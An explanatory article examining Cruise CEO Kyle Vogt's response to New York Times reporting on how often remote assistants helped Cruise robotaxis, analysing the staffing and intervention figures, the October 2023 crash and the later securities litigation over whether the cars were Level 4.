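# Kyle Vogt's response to reporting on Cruise's remote assistance staff

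## What did The New York Times report about Cruise's staff?

Cruise was an American company that ran robotaxis, which are taxis driven by an automated driving system with no human driver in the car. On 3 November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers helped the cars every few miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded on the forum Hacker News with a different account of what the figures measured. The issue was how much human help a car can need and still count as driverless.

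Vogt co-founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013. General Motors bought a majority stake in 2016, when the company had about 40 engineers, and held roughly 80 percent by 2023. Vogt became chief executive after Dan Ammann, a General Motors veteran, left at the end of 2021. Cruise began charging passengers for driverless rides in June 2022. The Fortune article *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...* (Mathews, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 former Cruise employees and contract workers. People who worked at Cruise in 2023 described Vogt as "laser-focused" on scale that year, and staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready.

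### The crash and the suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misread the frontal collision as a side impact, so instead of making an emergency stop, the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The blogger Dan Luu writes in his notes on the later investigation that the manoeuvre could have covered up to 100 feet. It ended early because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the system mistook the mismatch in wheel speeds for a faulty sensor.

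Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day, Cruise staff met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise published these findings in early 2024 after hiring the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead, and it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

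The California DMV had reached a harsher view months before. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, it immediately suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and public deployment. Its grounds included that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, but it soon withdrew its driverless cars across the United States, and eventually its human-driven ones. Vogt announced his resignation in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced with the date 20 November.

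### The staffing passage

The New York Times published *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) ten days after the suspension, while Cruise's fleet was idle. The article was mainly about how Cruise had dealt with regulators and how fast Vogt had wanted to expand. The staffing figures appeared about halfway through, in only a few sentences.

The New York Times reported that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, when driverless operations stopped. A "vast operations staff, with 1.5 workers per vehicle" supported the cars. Two people who knew how Cruise operated told the newspaper that the workers "intervened" to help a car once every 2.5 to five miles. In other words, the article said, workers frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it sent a cellular signal that it was in trouble.

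The wording of the staffing sentence is well documented. The technology blog dshr (2023) copied it within a week, and Gary Marcus quoted the same phrase in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, posted the day after the story. But "those vehicles" is ambiguous. It could mean all 400 cars, which gives 600 workers, or only the 200 in San Francisco, which gives 300. The 400 cars were presumably the driverless fleet rather than every vehicle with Cruise's software, since Luu's notes record a recall of 950 systems in November. The reporters gave a source for the rate of interventions, but none in the passage itself for the figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle.

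More important for what followed, the figure of 1.5 workers per car covers everyone who keeps the fleet running, including cleaners, mechanics and the people who charge the cars, as well as anyone who helps a car from a distance. The sentence doesn't specify how many of them did remote work. But the next sentence begins with "the workers" intervening, so a quick reader will think all 1.5 workers per car did so.

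Many people misread the figure. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, quoted the Times correctly but a few paragraphs later wrote of "1.5 external operators for every vehicle". That is a much stronger claim, because it would mean that Cruise had replaced each driver with one and a half remote operators. Marcus did add that nobody outside the company yet knew what the numbers referred to, and that the interventions might be for minor things.

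The blog dshr used the number more safely. It compared the daily costs of a robotaxi and an Uber car, and estimated that the robotaxi cost about $54 a day less before counting any staff. Adding 1.5 workers at an Uber driver's rate of pay brought the robotaxi's staff and equipment costs to $306 a day. The pay rate is debatable, but the calculation works equally well whether the workers are remote assistants or mechanics.

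### Remote assistance and remote driving

The reporters' other phrase, "remotely control a car", covers two jobs that engineers treat as separate. The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular area, speed range and kind of weather. If it fails or leaves those conditions, it must bring the car to a stable stop by itself. A Level 3 system can rely on a person who is ready to take over.

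In remote assistance (RA), a person elsewhere gives the car information when it cannot handle a situation, so that it can continue the trip. The person might suggest a path around a blocked lane or identify an object. The car's own system keeps driving throughout, so the person does not have to react in real time. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time.

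BSI (2023), from the British standards body, similarly specifies that remote assistance excludes the driving task, the fallback when the system fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. An earlier BSI definition, adapted from the SAE standard, describes remote driving as real-time performance of the driving task and gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), which gives guidance on running remote assistance and includes examples of what should trigger a request for help, appeared on 28 November 2023, after the cars were already in use and more than three weeks after the Times story.

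In December 2022 Cruise sent California's Public Utilities Commission a passenger safety plan, which stated that its remote advisers assisted cars but did not perform driving tasks (Cruise, 2022). Under the plan, a car that could not find its way, for example at a road blockage, requested help and joined a queue, and the system matched it with an adviser within seconds. The adviser could watch the feeds from the car's outward-facing cameras and see its lidar map, a picture of the surroundings built from laser pulses. The adviser then confirmed what an object was or helped the car find a way round.

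A smaller group of specially trained experts within the team could also instruct a car to pull over or change its "autonomous state", a term the plan does not define. They could lock the doors, sound the horn and switch on the hazard lights too. These powers go somewhat beyond answering a car's question, and a source describing them to a reporter might well have called them control, though none of them is steering. After the Times story, a Cruise spokesperson told CNBC that advisers supplied "wayfinding intel" and did not control the car remotely, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

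The safety plan also shows that the job titles could easily be misleading. Remote assistance was one of five teams supporting passengers. Customer support advisers talked to riders, a trust and safety team investigated complaints, emergency staff from OnStar (a service that had long handled crash response) called first responders, and field crews of two went to cars that could not continue. Cruise counted only customer support and OnStar as "remote operators" under the state's rule on recording conversations with passengers, which left out the remote assistance staff who helped the cars.

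### The control room in Scottsdale

The remote assistants worked in Scottsdale, Arizona, in a control room that ran 24 hours a day. Mathews describes hourly-paid agents in cubicles with three screens each, working ten hours a day, four days a week. They suggested routes to taxis that were stuck or could not determine how to proceed. They also spent some of their time monitoring Cruise's human-driven cars, and alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or began to blink too slowly. The same office housed customer service, incident management and roadside dispatch, which are also operations jobs.

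Because agents worked shifts, any ratio of workers to cars depends on whether it counts everyone employed or only those on duty. A week has 168 hours and each agent worked 40, so staffing one desk around the clock took 4.2 agents, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Cruise would therefore have employed several times as many assistants as were on duty at any moment, even if they worked only on driverless cars.

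One former agent told Mathews about trying to move a robotaxi while a man sat on the hood with his trousers down. On 2 October, remote assistance staff received a three-second video of the crash within seconds of it happening, but by then the car had begun to pull over.

The 2022 safety plan called for about a month of training, made up of a week in the classroom, two hours on a closed course and three weeks of shadowing. Advisers also had to pass certification exams before supporting cars on public roads. In November 2023, the spokesperson Gizmodo quoted described two weeks of training, including shadowing. Cruise may have shortened the course as its fleet grew, or the two figures may cover different things.

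### What Cruise had already said in public

Before the Times story, Cruise had described its cars as driverless. Vanian (2022), in *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear*, reported that Vogt did not mind others calling driver-support systems like Tesla's "self-driving", but preferred "driverless" for fully autonomous cars. In such a car, Vogt said, "You sit in the backseat and kick back and do nothing." Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, told Fortune in August 2022 that "there is no driver". In its safety plan that December, Cruise promised to teach passengers that the car operated safely on its own with "no human driver", and claimed that the system was Level 4.

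All of these statements are about who is in the car, or who or what is driving it. None of them rules out help from someone elsewhere, and the safety plan described that help at length about twenty pages after the words "no human driver". A rider who saw only the onboarding screens might still not have realized that people could help remotely.

Vogt had also discussed the remote staff in September 2022, when Reuters asked whether he could foresee a point at which Cruise would remove human overseers from its operations. "Well, my question would be, 'Why?'" he replied, adding that he could offer customers "peace of mind knowing there is always a human there to help". Carrier Management (2022), an insurance trade publication that ran the Reuters story, noted that Cruise had not previously acknowledged a long-term need for remote operators. Scott (2022), in *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need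 Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*, called the answer surprising and noted that California law in any case required a two-way link between a driverless car and a human operator.

In the same interview, Vogt said that Cruise's cars in San Francisco relied on humans less than 1 percent of the time, a lower share than he gave on Hacker News fourteen months later. Because this was a share of time, the public could not tell from it how many miles a car covered between requests or how many people Cruise employed to answer them. Marcus wrote that "we all knew that remote operators existed", but he had not known how often the cars relied on them.

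## What did Vogt answer, and do the numbers fit together?

On 5 November 2023, two days after the Times story, Vogt replied in a Hacker News discussion titled "GM's Cruise alleged to rely on human operators to achieve 'autonomous' driving". A reader pasted his full comment beneath Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, which summarises CNBC's coverage of the exchange. The pasted copy matches the passages that Gizmodo quoted and those that Hawkins quoted in The Verge's *Robotaxi companies have a serious trust issue*.

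### The comment, claim by claim

Vogt first wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance an average of 2–4% of the time "in complex urban environments". He later specified that he meant time in driverless mode. That is 72 to 144 seconds per hour of driving. He thought this was low enough that cutting it further would save little money.

The phrase "complex urban environments" mostly meant San Francisco. Cruise (2023) had said in a post on its safety record that its cars drove nearly all of their first million driverless miles there, among double-parked vehicles, construction zones and road closures. The company was also running cars in Austin and Phoenix by then, and Vogt didn't say whether his average included them.

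He wrote that the Times's figure of one intervention every 2.5 to five miles measured how often the cars started a remote assistance (RA) session, though he did not call the figure wrong. A session connects a car to a remote assistant and is counted from the car's request, whether or not the person ends up helping. By his account, many sessions ended before anyone looked, because the software asked for help early, "before it is certain it will need help". In many others, the car asked for confirmation that it was OK to proceed, and a person answered in seconds. Some took longer and involved guiding the car through "tricky situations".

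Vogt wrote that Cruise was "intentionally over staffed" for its small fleet to handle "localized bursts" of requests, and that he expected the ratio of assistants to cars to fall as the fleet grew. He also said he believed the Times's staffing numbers included people who "clean, charge, maintain, etc." That uncertainty is a little odd from a chief executive, who could have found out how many assistants he employed, but he may only have meant that he didn't know how the newspaper's source had counted.

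Vogt confirmed that the remote staff existed, that the cars asked for help about as often as the Times reported, and that people sometimes guided them through difficulties. He reinterpreted both of the newspaper's numbers and added one of his own. He disputed the word "intervened" because, in his account, a car could open a session without anyone intervening. He did not directly answer the claim that workers had to "remotely control" the cars, which a Cruise spokesperson denied the following day.

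### What Cruise told CNBC

CNBC asked Cruise for details on the Monday. Cruise's spokesperson, whom Gizmodo named as Tiffany Testo, replied that a driverless car triggered a session roughly every four to five miles, "not every 2.5 miles". According to Slashdot, she added that assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that there was roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars during driverless operations.

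Cruise directly contradicted the Times's numbers only in her correction to the mileage, and her range still falls within the newspaper's. The 2.5-mile figure might have come from an earlier month or a harder part of the city, but Cruise did not explain the difference.

These figures measure three different things. The mileage figure counts sessions that cars requested. Three seconds was the limit on the wait before someone answered, though one Slashdot commenter took it to be the average length of an intervention and argued from this that the cars were failing at problems people find easy. The 2–4% is a share of time. Testo said remote assistance was "in session" for that share, which suggests that it covers the whole of every session, including any part in which nobody was doing anything.

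Testo's figure is also in some tension with Vogt's account. If assistants answered 98% of sessions within three seconds, a car that solved its own problem "before the human even looks" usually had less than three seconds to do it. That could happen if, for instance, a delivery van pulled away just after the car asked for help. Or "answered" may mean that a connection opened, and the assistant took a few more seconds to look at the scene. Cruise may also have left sessions that the car ended early out of the figure, as some call centres leave out callers who hang up. Each reading implies a different number of sessions in which a person took part, and Cruise did not say which was right.

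### How long was a session?

Vogt gave no average session length, but his figures imply one, which is the time between sessions multiplied by the share of time in session. If a car averages 10 mph and starts a session every 4.5 miles, the middle of Testo's range, it starts one every 27 minutes. The average session would then last 32 seconds if the car is in session 2% of the time, and 65 seconds if it is 4%.

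The speed is the weakest assumption. In April and May 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2023 Final Report* (2024) measured average speeds on the city's main streets of 15.5 mph in the morning peak and 13.9 mph in the evening peak. A robotaxi also uses slower side streets and waits at the kerb for passengers, so 10 mph is plausible for all its time in driverless mode, though it could be too low. Faster cars would mean shorter sessions:

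| Miles between sessions | Average speed | Time between sessions | Session length at 2% | Session length at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 mph | 24 min | 29 s | 58 s |
| 4.5 | 10 mph | 27 min | 32 s | 65 s |
| 5 | 10 mph | 30 min | 36 s | 72 s |
| 4.5 | 13.9 mph | 19 min | 23 s | 47 s |
| 4.5 | 15.5 mph | 17 min | 21 s | 42 s |
| 2.5 | 10 mph | 15 min | 18 s | 36 s |

At 4.5 miles between sessions, a car would request help 2 to 3.5 times an hour. This is consistent with the rate of "a few times an hour" given in the blog post *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*

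If most sessions last only seconds, some must be much longer for the average to reach half a minute to a minute. Suppose that 80% of sessions last five seconds. The remaining fifth would have to average about two minutes and 20 seconds to bring the overall average up to 32 seconds, or about five minutes to bring it up to 65 seconds. If only half of the sessions lasted five seconds, the other half would have to average about one to two minutes. Cruise never published the split, so these percentages are illustrative.

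None of this contradicts Vogt, who did mention sessions that "take longer", but it shifts the emphasis from the quick confirmations he stressed to those longer sessions. In the 80% example, most requests are quick confirmations, but a car still has a long session about every 22 miles, or every two and a quarter hours, and these long sessions make up around nine-tenths of the assisted time.

### How many assistants did Cruise employ per car?

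The ratio of one assistant to 15–20 cars looks very different from 1.5 workers per car. Shifts explain part of the gap. Cruise promised live support around the clock during driverless operations, so if the ratio describes people on duty, it needed 4.2 agents working 40-hour weeks to fill each seat. Spread over 15–20 cars, that is 0.21 to 0.28 assistants employed per car.

That leaves out holidays, sickness, breaks and training. If these took up a quarter of paid time, a generous allowance, the result would rise to between 0.28 and 0.37. If Cruise put fewer cars on the road at night and cut its staff to match, the result would fall. Neither change would bring it close to 1.5. Cruise would have needed 22 to 30 people for every seat to reach that figure with assistants alone.

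The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* took the ratio to mean that Cruise "employs" one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If so, with staff split across round-the-clock shifts, each assistant on duty would have covered 63 to 84 cars. Since each car was in a session 2–4% of the time, an average of 1.3 to 3.4 sessions would have been open per assistant on duty. Assistants who took one session at a time could not have kept up, let alone answered 98% of requests within three seconds. Testo also tied the ratio to "driverless operations", so it much more likely meant one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars.

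On that reading, before any allowance for leave, remote assistants made up roughly 14 to 19% of the 1.5 workers per car. This supports Vogt's belief that the Times's figure included other jobs. Cruise's layoffs a few days later also support it. The company laid off contract workers who had supported its driverless service, and CBS News reported that they included customer service workers and people who cleaned, charged and serviced the cars. Cruise did not disclose how many lost their jobs, so the layoffs don't establish that these workers made up the other 1.2 or 1.3 per car.

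Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a stronger claim, telling Hawkins that one person was "now potentially assigned to each 'driverless' vehicle on the road". If Testo's figure was right, a remote assistant was covering at least 15 vehicles.

### How busy were the assistants?

If each car spends 2% of its time in a session, 15 cars keep one assistant busy 30% of the time. At 4%, 20 cars keep the assistant busy 80% of the time. This assumes that an assistant handles one session at a time and is occupied for all of it. Sessions that the car resolved alone would lower these percentages, and time spent finishing one task and turning to the next would raise them.

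Whether Cruise was "over staffed" depends on which end of that range is right. An assistant who is busy 30% of the time has plenty of spare time. At 80% there is little, and the three-second answers become hard to explain, because an assistant who alone handled a group of 20 cars would already be busy when most new requests came in.

Cruise's queue let a request go to any assistant who was free, and pooling staff this way shortens waits a lot. Call centres use a standard formula, Erlang C, to estimate waiting times in such a pool when requests arrive independently and at random. If all of the Times's 400 cars were on the road, with 20 assistants and each car in a session 4% of the time, about 21% of requests would wait longer than three seconds, far more than the 2% implied by Cruise's figure. At 3%, the assistants would be busy 60% of the time and only about 1.5% of requests would wait that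 long. A smaller pool needs more idle time to stay within the 2%. With 200 cars and ten assistants, the assistants could be busy a little under 50% of the time.

The figures fit together, except near the top of both ranges. With one assistant for every 20 cars and cars in sessions 4% of the time, Cruise could not plausibly have answered 98% of requests within three seconds. One assistant for every 15 cars would have been enough even at 4%, as long as the pool of assistants was large.

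Vogt said the extra staff were there to handle bursts of requests. This makes sense, because a road closure can stop several cars at once, whereas Erlang C assumes that cars ask for help independently. Suppose that an average of 12 sessions are open at a time and 20 assistants are on duty. If requests arrive singly, the number of open sessions typically varies by about 3.5 either side of 12. If cars ask in groups of five, it varies by about six, and demand exceeds 20 far more often.

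Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied this kind of problem for remote support centres in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. In their model, a car that expects trouble ahead sends out a batch of simulated scenarios, and several people respond at once. Cruise matched each car with one adviser, so the paper's staffing numbers don't apply to it, but the reasoning that staffing needs depend on batch size as well as average workload still does. Daw and colleagues also found that remote support needed far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

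Cruise's workload was heavier than some researchers had assumed. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed one five-minute request every 397 hours, based on the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated systems in California in 2018. That amounts to about 0.02% of driving time, so Cruise's 2–4% was roughly 100 to 200 times as much. The comparison is inexact because a disengagement is not a precautionary request for advice. According to the paper, the operators in Goodall's estimate could not cope if all the cars needed help at once and sent 147,000 requests.

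### What Vogt left out

The most important missing number is the share of sessions in which a person changed what the car did. Vogt wrote that "many" sessions resolved themselves and "many" were quick confirmations, but that could mean 30% or 90%. It's also unclear how much the confirmations mattered. If assistants almost always said yes, the car could probably have gone ahead alone, but if they said no one time in ten, they were preventing a lot of mistakes. Cruise presumably had the data to settle this, since one session every four to five miles would produce 200,000 to 250,000 sessions per million driverless miles.

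Vogt also published nothing an outsider could check. Cruise supplied the share of time, the response time and the staffing ratio, so their agreement shows only that the company's account was consistent. The mileage figure is better supported, because two people familiar with the operations gave the Times a similar range.

No rule required Cruise to disclose any of this. California made companies report their miles, vehicles and disengagements, but not how often remote staff helped. "Companies tend to only publicly report numbers that regulators force them to report," Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Hawkins, adding that they also report numbers they think flatter them. Vogt was still unusually open for the industry. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven other companies in February 2026 how often their remote staff helped their vehicles, all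 seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

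## Did the figures show that the cars were not autonomous?

Critics had little public information to go on. Gary Marcus compared Cruise to Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised medical tests from a few drops of blood and fooled customers and investors. He thought Cruise, too, might be selling something that could work someday as though it already worked. He suspected that if the cars had no human help, "all hell would break loose". He also reported that someone who had visited Cruise believed it used remote help "to create an illusion of stronger AI than they really have", though he admitted that he didn't know this source well.

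Marcus made the comparison conditional, writing that people needed to find out what the interventions were before passing judgement. After Vogt replied, Marcus added that Vogt had "essentially confirmed" that the cars needed very regular human intervention. Vogt had confirmed how often the cars requested help, but he had also begun to explain what the help consisted of, which Marcus had wanted to know.

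The Theranos comparison fits only part of what Cruise did. The company had not hidden its remote staff, but it had been much less open about how often the cars needed them.

Missy Cummings, a safety expert, told Marcus that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". In 2026, seven other companies refused to give Senator Markey their figures, which supports her point about secrecy but doesn't show that their cars rely on remote staff as heavily as Cruise's did.

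The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had ridden in the cars about 40 times, went further than either of them. In a reply to a reader in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II*, Brooks (2023) described his rides as having "no remote human in the driving loop". He later changed his mind. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, Brooks (2023) wrote that the cars "were not even autonomous", because human operators were intervening in almost 5 percent of rides.

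Vogt had given a share of time, not of rides. If a car asks for help at random, once every 4.5 miles on average, and a typical ride is three miles long, about half of all rides would include at least one request. So if Brooks meant any contact with a remote assistant, his figure was probably far too low. If he meant rides in which a person changed what the car did, Cruise never published that number.

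### The case for calling them autonomous

Cruise's defenders could appeal to the engineering definition in the SAE standard. Level 4 requires the car's system to do all the real-time driving, but the standard also provides for remote assistance. A car can therefore be Level 4 however often it requests help identifying an object, as long as it then drives itself past the object.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, made a different argument in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* He wrote that asking for help a few times an hour seems bad, but "it's not about safety". This is plausible if the car can wait safely for an answer. For example, a car that stops at a confusing road closure and asks for a route isn't in more danger because it did the same ten minutes earlier.

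The two sides partly meant different things by "autonomous". The word could describe a car that nobody else controls, one that stays safe if nobody answers its request for help, or one that can finish its trips without help. A car can meet the first two definitions but not the third. If it stops safely whenever it cannot determine how to proceed, then waits an hour for advice, it controls itself and endangers nobody, but it would be of little use as a taxi.

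### Who controlled the car?

The share of time that remote staff spend helping a car doesn't show whether they are driving it. Staff who respond to a car's requests for guidance half the time aren't driving it remotely, even though they spend far more time on it than staff who steer a car 2% of the time. Companies also differ in what they let remote staff do. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so 2–4% of the time at Tesla could involve quite different work from 2–4% at Cruise.

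This problem came up in court when GM investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives for securities fraud. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), a summary by the investors' lawyers, describes the cars as "highly dependent on remote operators". In a March 2025 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *In re*, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge has to treat the investors' factual allegations as true, so she did not decide what had happened.

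Kumar dismissed most of the claims about the phrase "fully driverless". She held that reasonable investors would have taken the phrase to mean that no safety driver sat in the car, partly because Cruise and the press had repeatedly disclosed the remote operators. She found both of the Times's figures, on staffing and on how often the cars received help, consistent with that meaning.

Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, had used stronger words in October 2021, when he told investors that Cruise's cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought an investor could reasonably take this to mean no human input at all, but dismissed the claim later in the same ruling because the investors had not shown that Ammann knew about the cars' reliance on remote operators or recklessly ignored it. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) wrongly presents the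 claim as having survived.

The claim about "Level 4" did survive against Vogt, Cruise and its chief operating officer, Gil West. The investors alleged that remote operators took over the driving 2–4% of the time, for example by directing cars to reverse or make U-turns. They argued, and the defendants did not dispute, that a system isn't Level 4 if a remote person does any part of the driving within its set conditions, including perceiving the road or deciding how to manoeuvre.

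Their use of the number seems inconsistent with what Vogt said. His 2–4% covered all the time the cars spent in remote assistance. If, as he said, many sessions ended before a person did anything, people directed the cars for less time than that, possibly much less.

The investors' legal test is also broad. An assistant who tells a car that an object is a plastic bag is helping it perceive the road, and one who suggests a way round a lorry is helping it decide how to manoeuvre. Read literally, the test would rule out most remote assistance, even though the SAE standard provides for it. A narrower reading is that the car's system remains the driver as long as it evaluates the advice and carries out the manoeuvre itself. U-turns and reversing are harder to classify. An assistant who proposed a path that the car could reject seems to have been giving advice, but if the car had to follow the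 path, the assistant had made at least one of the driving decisions. Vogt had written only that assistants guided cars through "tricky situations", which could describe either.

Kumar cited Vogt's comment against him when she found it plausible that he had at least recklessly disregarded the truth about Level 4. She also cited allegations that he received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened. Vogt has since had reason to be careful about the subject, and he declined to comment when Mathews wrote about Cruise, including its remote assistants, in 2024.

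In February 2026 Kumar released GM and its executives from the suit (Bloomberg Law, *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis*, 2026). The claims she dismissed then concerned statements that Cruise was ready to make money. *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, explains that the GM defendants had not made those statements. At the end of May the investors asked Kumar to let them sue on behalf of all affected shareholders (Kim, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*, 2026). The question of whether Cruise's cars really were Level 4 was still open.

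### Did it stay safe if nobody answered?

The 2–4% figure doesn't answer this question either, because it covers the time when a car was connected to an assistant, and the question is what the car does alone. It would presumably stop, but stopping isn't always safe. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles, and argued that a proper Level 4 system would have found somewhere better to stop. Cruise and GM replied that stopping was what Level 4 called for. The standard allows a car to stop in its lane in some circumstances and calls for more in others, so Kumar left the dispute for later.

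Brooks described a frightening ride on 19 October 2023. His Cruise taxi braked hard in the middle of an intersection, with nothing in front of it, while another car was coming fast down the hill towards it. The other driver slowed, and the taxi moved on. Brooks guessed that the software froze when it predicted a collision, but said he didn't know.

The crash on 2 October shows how little a remote assistant can do when the car makes a mistake at speed. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the timing in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, as an appendix to Quinn Emanuel's report. After the car hit the pedestrian, events went as follows:

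| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The car came to its first stop |
| 1.83 s | It began to move again, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | Its software registered a fault from the mismatched wheel speeds |
| 8.8 s | It came to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Luu describes the three-second video sent to remote assistance as low-resolution footage, with sound, of the moments immediately after the collision. The recording can't have been complete until three seconds after the impact, by which time the car had been moving again for more than a second. An assistant who then watched all of it would have had at most 2.8 seconds to realize that someone was under the car and stop it. Exponent assumed that a driver takes two to three seconds just to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Under Cruise's safety plan, some remote staff could make a car pull over, but that was no use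 here because the car was already pulling over by mistake.

What the assistants saw is less clear. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote team about a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and said "You could see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply, so the firm could not check their accounts.

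Cruise's internal messages also conflict on the timing. At 3:45 the next morning Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote that the car drove forward during the first remote assistance session. According to Luu's notes, West told other leaders less than three hours later that it had moved before remote assistance connected. Wood may have counted the video as part of the session while West meant the live connection, but this is a guess.

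According to a third document, notes from a meeting that morning, Wood planned to explain that remote assistance had characterized the crash as a "minor collision", and that pulling over was the car's designed response. That makes it sound as though a person's judgement had set the car moving. Exponent found instead that the car's software had misjudged where the impact was. The timing supports this finding, because the car started moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, before the three-second video could have been complete.

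Federal regulators had asked Cruise that same morning whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. State regulators heard an account that made the human help sound more useful than it was. In a declaration filed with California's utilities commission (CPUC, 2023), an official recalled a Cruise employee saying that the car had "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". The employee did not mention that the car had then driven on.

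If "autonomous" refers to control, the crash was an autonomous car's mistake. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. More remote staff would hardly have helped, and the same accident could have happened even if the 2–4% figure had been zero.

Human advice can also cause a mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US safety investigators, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and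 the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi.

Nobody was driving the Waymo remotely. The agent gave it a one-word answer, and the car steered, accelerated and passed the bus by itself. But the car had been stopped until it got that answer, and it would probably have stayed there a while longer without it. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this account in March. Remote assistance may not be the main problem, because the local school district had also reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had issued a recall in December to update its software.

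All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said that its system "can also reject" suggestions from remote assistance. The office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and it might. A system can use its sensors to check whether a suggested path runs through a parked car, but checking an assistant's answer is much harder when the system requested help because it couldn't determine the answer confidently itself.

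So Templeton's claim needs a qualification. A high rate of requests doesn't mean that a car is dangerous, but an assistant could get any answer wrong. Cruise's cars started at least 200,000 sessions per million miles. Cruise published nothing on how often its assistants were wrong, but with that many sessions, even rare errors would add up. For example, a hypothetical rate of one dangerous answer in 10,000 sessions would have meant at least 20 dangerous answers per million miles.

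### Could it finish its trips alone?

According to Vogt's figures, Cruise's cars spent 2–4% of their time in remote assistance and requested it every few miles, so the fleet did not normally run without people. But the figures don't show how many trips would have failed without that help, because Cruise's software requested it early and sometimes solved the problem itself.

The answer depends almost entirely on how many requests were essential, meaning that the car would otherwise have been stuck. At the same rate of one request every 4.5 miles, about one three-mile ride in eight would have failed without help if a fifth of requests were essential. If only one request in a hundred was essential, about one ride in 150 would have failed. A taxi service might survive the lower failure rate, but the higher one would be a disaster.

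In March 2021, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that the software had to handle every situation on the road, "not just what's 98% of what you see". Her figure was a share of situations, while Vogt's was a share of time, so the similar numbers are a coincidence. Kumar read her statement as describing what Cruise still had to demonstrate, not what it had already done. Even so, cars that were asking for help every few miles in late 2023 hadn't clearly reached that goal.

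Some trips failed even with help. A former employee whom the investors cite as a witness said that field staff went out "almost every night" to drive malfunctioning cars back. Mathews reported that San Francisco officials complained repeatedly about disabled Cruise cars blocking traffic. These accounts don't give a failure rate, and a large fleet can have a breakdown every night even if most of its rides go well. But they are better evidence than the 2–4% figure for the claim that Cruise's cars could not yet run a taxi service by themselves.

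## Did remote staffing shrink as robotaxi fleets grew?

A robotaxi service that relies on human help can still make money if the help is cheap, and Vogt thought Cruise's was. Gizmodo quoted him as seeing no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and he expected Cruise to need fewer assistants per car as its fleet grew. Cruise closed before anyone could check his prediction, so the best available test is Waymo, Google's sister company, which had a much larger fleet by 2026.

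### What did remote help cost?

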